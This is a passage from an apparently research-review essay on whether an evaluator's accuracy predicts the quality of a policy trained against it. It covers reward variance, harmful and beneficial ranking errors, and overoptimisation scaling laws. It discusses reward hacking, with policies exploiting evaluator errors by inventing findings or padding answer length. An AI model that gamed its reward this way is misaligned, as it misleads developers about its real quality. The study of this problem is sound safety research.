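If training on the gold reward raises the gold reward score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, mainly because proxies with nearly the same accuracy often gave quite different results, but that seems harsh for correlations of this size.

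They also worked out what accuracy would predict if a proxy's errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus a random error, that the two are independent, and that both follow bell curves. Their equations then reduce to a simple relationship between the accuracy *a* on random pairs and the share *s* of a high proxy score that reflects real quality:

$$s = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

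An accuracy of 60% gives a share of about 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives about 90%. If errors were pure noise, two evaluators with the same accuracy would always be equally good. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this curve, so some of the errors must have had more structure than pure noise, which fits the bullet-point example.

### When the less accurate evaluator gives the better policy

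Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models work best. They trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the team saved versions of each at many stages of training. The versions' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three model sizes, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

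The main weakness of this study is that it used three other reward models to score the policies. These were right only 70%, 78% and 71% of the time, about as often as the best of the reward models being tested. A policy could therefore score highest because the scorer's errors favored it. Chen and colleagues also note that they used one dataset and one reward model architecture. I wouldn't conclude from this study that developers should aim for medium accuracy.

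Lai and colleagues provide a modern example of the same reversal. They gave an 8-billion-parameter judge extra training that rewarded correct verdicts. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7 to 89.2, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the original judge. The half-point difference could easily be noise, so the more useful finding is that a 6.5-point gain in accuracy brought no visible benefit.

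Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart an evaluator scores good and bad responses. In Chen and colleagues' study, the best reward models often spread their scores differently from the most accurate ones. Razin and colleagues argue that this spread, called reward variance, matters alongside accuracy.

### Attempts to build a better predictor

If ordinary accuracy predicts the trained policy poorly, a different measure of the evaluator might predict it better. The most direct attempt to find one uses votes from real people. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of the same name, which they built by checking many candidate measures against the resulting policies.

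They used each of nine reward models to choose among the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

- Accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor among the measures based on human votes.
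- How well a reward model ranked whole language models, as opposed to single responses, had almost no correlation with the outcome.
- Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome among top reward models.
- Judging a reward model by its weakest categories of prompt, rather than its average, raised the correlation to as much as 0.80.

Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, which would explain the last result. This is plausible, but they compared many measures, categories and ways of combining them on only nine reward models, so the best figure is likely to be too high. DPO also never uses the reward model to score new responses from the policy as it changes. In that respect it is closer to best-of-n than to PPO, and Frick and colleagues say that other measures may matter more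 for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

Wen and colleagues tried an easier improvement, testing reward models on more responses per prompt. Going from two responses to five, which raises the number of comparisons from one to ten, increased the average Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The estimates also varied less than half as much around these averages. Extra responses take more work to label, but when the number of human comparisons was fixed, using more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n and made no significant difference for PPO.

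The same study suggests that testing an evaluator on responses from the model it will train does not reliably make its accuracy more predictive. For PPO, the correlation rose only from 0.61 on the original mix of responses to 0.65, and for best-of-n it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative test measured how well reward models distinguished excellent responses from middling ones, presumably because training pushes the policy towards the top of the quality range.

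*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good in general but only one suits the person who asked. The paper tests whether a reward model's accuracy on these pairs predicts policy performance, using six reward models and a very small policy of 0.5 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation, best-of-16 | Spearman correlation, PPO |
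|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark beats both of its rivals, but 0.37 is still low. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a faithful predictor, partly because it scores 0.93 out of 1 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. With six reward models, ranking the best one first accounts for about two thirds of the maximum NDCG score. The benchmark did rank the best one first, but it ranked the second best last.

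Lai and colleagues report the highest correlations of all. Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reason are right, and it had a correlation of between 0.92 and 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies. Ordinary accuracy managed only 0.22 to 0.38. This is promising, but the team devised the measure to explain why RRM-32B had failed, and RRM-32B is one of the judges in the correlation. The test also relies heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. (People checked 53 of those decisions and mostly agreed.)

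Shang and colleagues propose another alternative, harm-aware accuracy, which accounts for some ranking errors doing more damage in training than others. It usually correlates better with the trained model's performance, but the correlation can still be weak.

### What can raise or lower a correlation

With so few evaluators, a single one can determine the result. The three studies below report enough numbers to repeat the calculation with one evaluator left out.

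| Test | All evaluators | Evaluator left out | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 0.72 (17 reward models) | The worst reward model | 0.21 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 0.37 (7 judges) | RRM-32B | 0.81 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO (Spearman) | 0.37 (6 reward models) | The least accurate reward model | 0.90 |

The right-hand column isn't necessarily the correct one, because the collapse with RRM-32B really happened and is the kind of failure a forecaster wants to anticipate. But a single judge makes accuracy look nearly useless in the second study, and without that judge accuracy looks fairly useful. On the remaining six judges, the fidelity score has a correlation of 0.90, so its advantage over accuracy nearly disappears.

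The plateau has a similar effect. Leaving out all three of Malik and colleagues' deliberately bad reward models changes the correlation for PPO from 0.72 to −0.72, because the Llama-based reward models score highest but produce poor policies. Among the nine on the plateau, the correlation is −0.26, which means little because those policies hardly differ. One could honestly report any of these correlations, and each would give a different impression.

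A standard formula shows how uncertain a correlation *r* from *n* evaluators is. The 95% interval runs between

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The correlation of 0.87 from 113 reward models has a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91. The correlation of 0.80 that Frick and colleagues found with nine reward models has an interval of 0.29 to 0.96, which doesn't account for their having picked the best of many measures. The correlation of 0.37 from seven judges has an interval of −0.53 to 0.88, which rules out very little. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent evaluators. Many reward models share a base model and training data, and the 90 pairs of Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models.

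Testing each evaluator on more examples doesn't solve this problem. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing out that they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes each accuracy precise but still leaves only six accuracies.

The range of accuracies matters as well. Suppose that accuracy and outcome follow a straight line with some scatter, and that the correlation is 0.87 across a wide range of evaluators. If we look only at evaluators whose accuracies are a quarter as spread out, the line and the scatter stay the same, but the correlation falls to

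$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.87}{\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2 + (0.25 \times 0.87)^2}} \approx 0.40.$$

Lai and colleagues' judges all scored between 72.9 and 76.3 on HelpSteer3, so a low correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the trained policies is partly to be expected. But a forecaster usually compares a laboratory's new evaluator with its previous one, and those two will probably have similar scores as well, so the correlation within a narrow range is the relevant one.

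Finally, the answer depends on how researchers score the policies. Consider again the 8-billion-parameter judge that Lai and colleagues made more accurate:

| Policy | Average of three mathematics and science tests | Average of three chat tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| Trained with the original judge | 67.4 | 59.6 |
| Trained with the more accurate judge | 63.6 | 64.1 |

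The more accurate judge produced the better policy on the chat tests but the worse one on mathematics and science, where both policies were worse than the model they started from. A researcher who used only one kind of test would have reached a confident conclusion about whether a judge's accuracy predicts the trained policy, but that conclusion would have depended on which kind they used.

Chat benchmark scores can also reward style. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, used ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, to compare policies trained with reward models of different sizes, adjusting the scores for style. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to gain by writing longer answers, while those trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept their answer lengths much more stable and had higher adjusted scores. Without the adjustment, the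 smaller reward model would have looked better than it was. The report also found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce policies with higher ArenaHard scores.

For alignment, the bigger problem is that these outcomes mostly measure capability or popularity. None of the seven tests in the best-of-16 experiment checks whether a model behaves harmfully. Wen and colleagues come closest, because they analysed safety prompts separately. Accuracy on those prompts had a Spearman correlation with the safety results of 0.69 for best-of-n and 0.53 for PPO. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted the safety results about equally well (0.71 and 0.52). The gold reward used to score those results was itself a reward model, so even they don't measure harm directly.

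### Questions to ask about a reported correlation

When a laboratory or a benchmark's creators report that accuracy predicts results, a forecaster should ask the following:

- **How did they optimise the policy?** A correlation from best-of-n applies to products that choose among several responses. It shouldn't go into a forecast about a model trained with policy gradients.
- **How many evaluators did they use, and can I see each one?** With fewer than about 20, I would want the individual results, so that I could leave out each evaluator in turn.
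- **Do the evaluators resemble the ones in my forecast?** If the laboratory is choosing between two good evaluators, a correlation that depends on including terrible ones is irrelevant. The policy and evaluator should also be related in the way that the laboratory's own are.
- **What was the outcome, and who scored it?** A forecast about harmful behaviour needs a correlation with harmful behaviour, scored by something more reliable than the evaluators on trial.
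- **Which version of the policy did they score?** Results for the best checkpoint can hide a collapse that a developer without a good independent test would not notice in time.
- **Did they choose the measure before seeing the results?** If not, it needs a second test on new evaluators.

Without good answers, a forecaster can assume by default that the plateau applies. Suppose a laboratory that trains with PPO announces that its reward model has improved from 60 to 68 on RewardBench 2. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, two matched reward models that scored 60.0 produced policies averaging 59.5 and 60.1, and two that scored 68.0 and 68.5 produced policies averaging 60.4 and 59.8. On that evidence, the announcement should barely change the forecast for the policy, although an improvement from 20 to 50 should change it a lot.

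## Diagnosing why an accurate evaluator can be a poor teacher

An evaluator can rank every response correctly and still teach a policy almost nothing. Razin and colleagues proved that policy gradient training is slow when the evaluator's scores are too close together. This may explain part of the plateau in PPO results. The plateau may also be partly due to some ranking errors doing much more damage than others, and a few even helping.

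### Order and spread

Reward variance measures how widely an evaluator's scores vary over the responses that a particular policy gives to a particular prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - \bar{r})^2\right],$$

where y is a response drawn from the policy, r(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Responses that the policy almost never writes barely affect it.

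Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A, B or C, each a third of the time. Their gold rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Two evaluators score the responses as follows.

| | Close scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 1, 0, 0.5 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.17 |
| Average gold reward after one update | 0.501 | 0.530 |

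The last row assumes the simplest kind of policy, which stores one adjustable number (a logit) for each response. A higher logit makes a response more likely. Each update changes a response's logit by its probability times the gap between its score and the average score. A's logit rises by 0.003 with the close scores and by 0.17 with the spread-out scores. The evaluator that wrongly ranks C above B therefore raises the gold reward about 27 times as much.

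This advantage may not last. If the second evaluator had confused A and B instead, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0, the average gold reward would still rise to 0.525 after one update, but it would then fall back to 0.5 as the policy converged on B.

### Why low variance makes training slow

Razin and colleagues asked how long it takes for a policy's average reward on some prompt to rise by a fixed amount. Their theorem gives a minimum time:

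$$t \geq \frac{C}{(\text{average reward variance at the start of training})^{1/3}}.$$

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The result holds for both the gold and proxy rewards, regardless of the evaluator's accuracy. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to changes in its parameters.

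The proof has three steps:

1. When variance is low, most responses score close to the average and so have little effect on the policy. A few may score far from the average, but Chebyshev's inequality limits how probable they can be. If "far" means further than c, their total probability is at most Var/c². The responses close to the average contribute at most an amount proportional to c, and the others at most an amount proportional to Var/c². Choosing c to balance the two limits the whole gradient to a multiple of Var^(1/3).
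2. A small gradient could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance grows at a rate of at most a multiple of Var^(4/3), so it stays low for a long time if it starts low.
3. The policy's parameters therefore barely move during this time, and no average reward can change much.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. It also gives only a lower bound, which is loose because C shrinks with the square of the maximum response length. A forecaster therefore can't use it to estimate how many steps a real training run will need. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, provides a partial converse. It proves that, for a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But this improvement is in the training reward, which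 may not reflect what the developer wants.

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling the scores to increase their variance did not change their results. Multiplying all the scores by 10, for example, makes the variance 100 times higher, but training programs estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses, so rescaling also amplifies the noise in that estimate. The usual form of GRPO rescales automatically, by dividing the difference between each response's score and its group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It would treat scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 just like scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. This helps if the small gaps are correct, but in a real reward model they are probably the least reliable.

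Low reward variance is a particular problem for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a policy gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and a perfect safety judge scores harmful responses 0 and all others 1. The reward variance is then about 0.001. If the training program samples eight responses at a time, more than 99% of the groups will contain no harmful response, and the policy will learn nothing from them. A more accurate judge can't fix this, so the developer would need prompts that provoke the misbehaviour more often.

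### Evidence from training runs

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the responses came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking the gold reward's scores 1,000-fold on half the prompts, which kept the ranking perfect but removed most of the spread in those scores. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the gold reward itself.

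They put all the scores on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses. A within-prompt variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the variation was between responses to the same prompt, and the rest was between prompts.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
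| Reward model, 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Shrunken gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the shrunken gold reward improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, a proxy reward worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward scores of the proxy-trained policies levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

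After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The best predictor was a simple average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94. (For this average, the team combined accuracy on the policy's own responses with accuracy on other models' responses.)

These correlations cover only six reward models, because they leave out the unmodified gold reward. The confidence interval formula used earlier gives a range of 0.07 to 0.98 for variance and −0.89 to 0.69 for on-policy accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The contrast between the two correlations depends entirely on the sixth model, the shrunken gold reward, which was bound to teach slowly because it gave almost no signal on half the prompts.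 Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts or the amount of shrinkage made no significant difference to the trends.

They also repeated the experiment in four other ways, all with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The table gives correlations with the increase in gold reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
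| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different method of scaling the scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The result for variance was 0.83 in one experiment and between 0.26 and 0.41 in the other four. In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could predict little. The combined measure did well in four of the five experiments. A forecaster has good reason to distrust an evaluator with very low variance, but much less reason to prefer one with a variance of 0.6 over one with 0.5.

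### The same evaluator with different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the evaluator. An evaluator that only distinguishes fluent text from garbled text teaches a weak policy a lot but a fluent policy almost nothing, because all of the fluent policy's responses get similar scores. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that two evaluators can each teach one group of policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, even if all the policies start with the same average gold reward.

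They then trained several policies with four public reward models. A reward model called RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest increase in gold reward for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had fine-tuned on example responses (0.320, compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the others). The same reward model produced the smallest increase for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B (0.097, compared with 0.101 to 0.124). However, when they used GRPO instead of RLOO, a simpler policy gradient method, the four reward models were about equally good for the first policy.

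All four reward models had about half as much variance on the instruction-tuned version as on the other. Developers usually start each generation from a better policy, so an evaluator that worked well for training the last model may be less useful for training the next one.

Shang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier Princeton study, give a more dramatic example. They trained policies with 13 reward models and ran each combination three times. One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of preference examples correctly, which put it near the middle of the 13.

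| Policy | Change in gold reward with internlm2-1_8b-reward | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 (the best of 13) | +0.21 to +0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 (the worst) | +0.24 to +0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 (the worst) | +0.35 to +0.46 |

The three runs gave similar results, so the collapse in the last row was not a fluke. Lineage, which Malik and colleagues suggested as the reason for their own mismatch, can't fully explain such differences. The best reward model for both Llama policies was built from a Llama model, but so was the second worst for the larger policy.

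### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Low variance explains why an accurate evaluator can teach slowly, but not why two evaluators with similar accuracy and variance might produce different policies. Shang and colleagues looked at which errors an evaluator makes and classified them by their effect on the gold reward during policy gradient training. The examples here use a hypothetical policy that summarizes reports.

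An evaluator's error is harmful when it gives a high score to a bad response. If the evaluator gives its top score to fluent summaries with invented findings, the policy learns to invent findings. A middling score can also do harm if the policy already writes such summaries often, because it may keep writing them.

A benign error has little effect on training. Suppose the policy's average score is 0.6, and the evaluator gives a garbled summary 0.2 when it deserves 0. Because 0.2 is still below average, training makes garbled summaries less likely anyway. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes is also benign, at least at first. But the proof requires the response to be rare, and the required rarity grows exponentially with the length of training, so it gives little reason to dismiss an exploit that a policy might discover during a long run.

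A beneficial error gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy writes often. For example, a policy might write an excellent summary 1% of the time, a mediocre one 69% and a bad one 30%. The gold rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the values Shang and colleagues used in a simulation. The table shows how each response's logit changes in the first update.

| Summary | Trained on the gold reward | Trained on a proxy that scores the mediocre summary −1 |
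|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +0.007 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | +0.371 | −0.014 |
| Bad | −0.379 | −0.006 |

With the gold reward, the mediocre summary gains about 50 times as much as the excellent one because the policy writes it more often, and the excellent summary becomes less likely. With the incorrect proxy, only the excellent summary gains. Shang and colleagues prove that, if the best response is initially rare enough, a policy trained on the gold reward can stay stuck on the mediocre response for arbitrarily longer than one trained on such a proxy.

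This example also shows the limits of reward variance as a measure. At the start, the variance is 0.68 under the gold reward and 0.04 under the proxy, yet the proxy is the better teacher. Training on the gold reward slows later, when the policy writes the mediocre summary nearly every time and the variance collapses.

The theory covers a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model. The result also changes if the excellent and mediocre responses are very similar, because learning to write one then helps with the other. In that case, a low score for the mediocre response may be a mistake.

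Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave it prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. But the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only roughly half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither.

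Judges that add up points for each criterion met also give partial credit. If politeness and clear formatting are easy to learn and admitting uncertainty is hard, a policy might learn only the easy behaviors, even if the judge assesses every criterion correctly.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this classification to design harm-aware accuracy. It does not penalize a ranking error if the worse response scores below the policy's average on that prompt, because training is then unlikely to reinforce that response. Suppose the policy averages 0.6 and the evaluator gives the better response 0.3. The error is not penalized if the worse response scores 0.4, but it is if that response scores 0.7.

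The measure has to be recalculated for each policy, but this only requires sampling and scoring some responses (the team used ten per prompt), which takes little compute compared with training.

The team tested it on four policies and the 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table shows results for three of the policies, calculated from the team's published figures. All correlations are Spearman correlations with the increase in gold reward. The last two columns show how much of the best available increase a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scored highest on each measure.

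| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, ordinary accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies but no better for OLMo. It selected the same reward model all three times, so the perfect choices for the Llama policies may be partly luck. It also did not predict the collapse with internlm2-1_8b-reward, which had a harm-aware accuracy of 85.0% for that policy and tied for eighth out of 13.

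Another variant gave more weight to responses the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help. All the measures did much worse when the team calculated them on questions from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can do, because rankings don't show how much better one response is than another.

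### Checks to run on a new evaluator

A developer with a more accurate evaluator can find out fairly cheaply whether it is likely to produce a better policy:

1. Sample responses from the policy that the evaluator will train, using the actual training prompts. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with 10 responses each. Score the same responses with the old evaluator and the new one.
2. Put both sets of scores on the same scale and compare the variance within each prompt. The average isn't enough, because an evaluator may separate responses well on half the prompts and hardly at all on the rest.
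3. Have people or a trusted independent evaluator check the responses that score above the policy's average, since training will reinforce those. High variance is dangerous if these scores are wrong. RM-Gemma-2B, one of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but never the largest gain in gold reward.
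4. Look at the mediocre responses that the policy writes most often. If they score well above average and better responses are rare, the policy may get stuck.
5. Train briefly with each evaluator, using the intended algorithm, and compare the policies on a held-out measure at several points. Best-of-n results are no substitute. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), reward models trained by three different methods performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly made the policy worse in PPO.
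6. Repeat the first four checks on the partly trained policy, because both the variance and the common mistakes will have changed.

The fifth check is the most informative because it measures the policy directly. If a laboratory reports only the first four, a forecaster could reasonably expect some improvement but should forecast a wide range of outcomes. The planned training length also matters. Over a short run, an evaluator with well-separated scores can produce a better policy than a more accurate evaluator, but over a long run the less accurate evaluator's errors have more time to shape the policy.

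## Estimating how much optimisation an evaluator can withstand

Optimising against an imperfect evaluator can improve a policy for a while and then make it worse, so whether a better evaluator helps depends partly on how hard the developer optimises against it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect systematically in 2022, and later researchers have often reused their design and equations.

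### The two laws

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO. They scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for the starting policy.

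One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
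| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy found the right answer among 10 candidates and dropped it for a tornado when it had 100. Results for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, the average gold reward R is

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d\,(a - b \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

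In the best-of-n law, a is the gold reward that each unit of distance brings at the start, and b is how quickly that return shrinks as the policy moves away. In the reinforcement learning law, a is the reward at d = 1, and b again controls the decline. (This second law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.)

The square root has a theoretical basis. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if gold rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no method can raise the average gold reward by more than √2 × d. For the best of 12 responses, d is 1.25, so the limit is 1.77. Always picking the response with the highest gold reward would raise the average by 1.63.

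Setting the slope of each law to zero gives the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | twice the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

(A caption in the 2022 paper gives a/2b as the height of the best-of-n peak, but that is its location.)

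Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. Few results in this field have passed a test like that, although taking 60 times as many samples raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning law has weaker support, because the team only checked that a curve fitted at small distances predicted the scores they had already measured at larger ones. They found no satisfactory law for the proxy score.

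### How a better evaluator can bring no gain

In this example with invented numbers, a developer replaces an evaluator that has a = 1 and b = 0.4 with a better one that has the same a but b = 0.3. The table gives the gold reward for best-of-n sampling.

| Candidates per prompt | d | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.625 (peak) | 0.781 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.556 | 0.833 (peak) |
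| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.000 | 0.625 |

If the developer keeps sampling 12 candidates, the new evaluator raises the gold reward from 0.625 to 0.781. With 43 candidates, the gold reward would reach 0.833. But if the developer also has more computing power, trusts the new evaluator more, and samples 1,400 candidates, the gold reward is 0.625, the same as the old evaluator gave with 12. The proxy score would keep rising, so the developer could not detect the loss from its own numbers. The new evaluator is still better, since the old one would have given no gain with 1,400 candidates, but the extra optimisation cancels the improvement.

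Raychev and colleagues found a similar pattern in creative-writing experiments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving a verdict on preference data, which raised its accuracy from about 60% to about 83%. They then trained one policy with the improved judge and one with the original. The gold evaluator rated both policies on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original judge was at 542. A forecast based on the judges' accuracy would have correctly predicted which policy peaked higher, but not which finished with the higher rating.

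Training the judge for longer had a similar effect. A version saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

### Evaluator size, policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size, so almost all the benefit of a larger evaluator came from the fall in b. More preference data also raised gold scores, though the coefficients changed less regularly.

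Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak depends exponentially on the ratio of a to b, so a small error in b can move it a long way. For example, with invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 after 55 nats. If b is really 0.18, it peaks at 1.86 after 106 nats. An error of 10% in b therefore changes the forecaster's estimate of the safe amount of training by a factor of almost two.

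It is less clear whether larger policies exploit an evaluator faster. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues tested four sizes, and with judges that reason first, the larger policies peaked sooner:

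| Policy size | Approximate step at which the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end of the 460 steps |
| 4 billion | 320 |
| 8 billion | 130 |

These results don't strictly conflict, because one study measured distance and the other counted steps. They still matter for a developer who moves to a larger policy and keeps the old training schedule. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached higher gold ratings with judges that give a verdict straight away. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews reports that overoptimisation and reward hacking ease, worsen or hardly change as models grow. Most of the comparisons it covers use only two to five model sizes from one family.

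Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without it. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

A separate calculation shows why a weak penalty is dangerous. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to the penalised training problem. The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose all responses deserve the same score, but the evaluator overrates one of them by a point, and the starting policy produces that response once in 100,000 attempts.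 With λ = 0.5, the trained policy produces it about 7 times as often, which is still rare, but with λ = 0.1 it does so 18% of the time.

A strong penalty also limits improvement. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the equivalent setting in their method from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Their policies had been changing too little at the higher setting, so a developer who tightened the penalty as a precaution would have lost most of the benefit.

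### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types in 2018, and Gao and colleagues used these types to interpret a and b.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Term affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is quality plus random error, and optimisation selects for both | The top-scoring answer is partly lucky | a |
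| Causal | The evaluator rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy pads its answers | a |
| Extremal | A pattern in the evaluator's training data breaks down outside it | Longer answers were better up to a page, and the policy writes ten pages | b |
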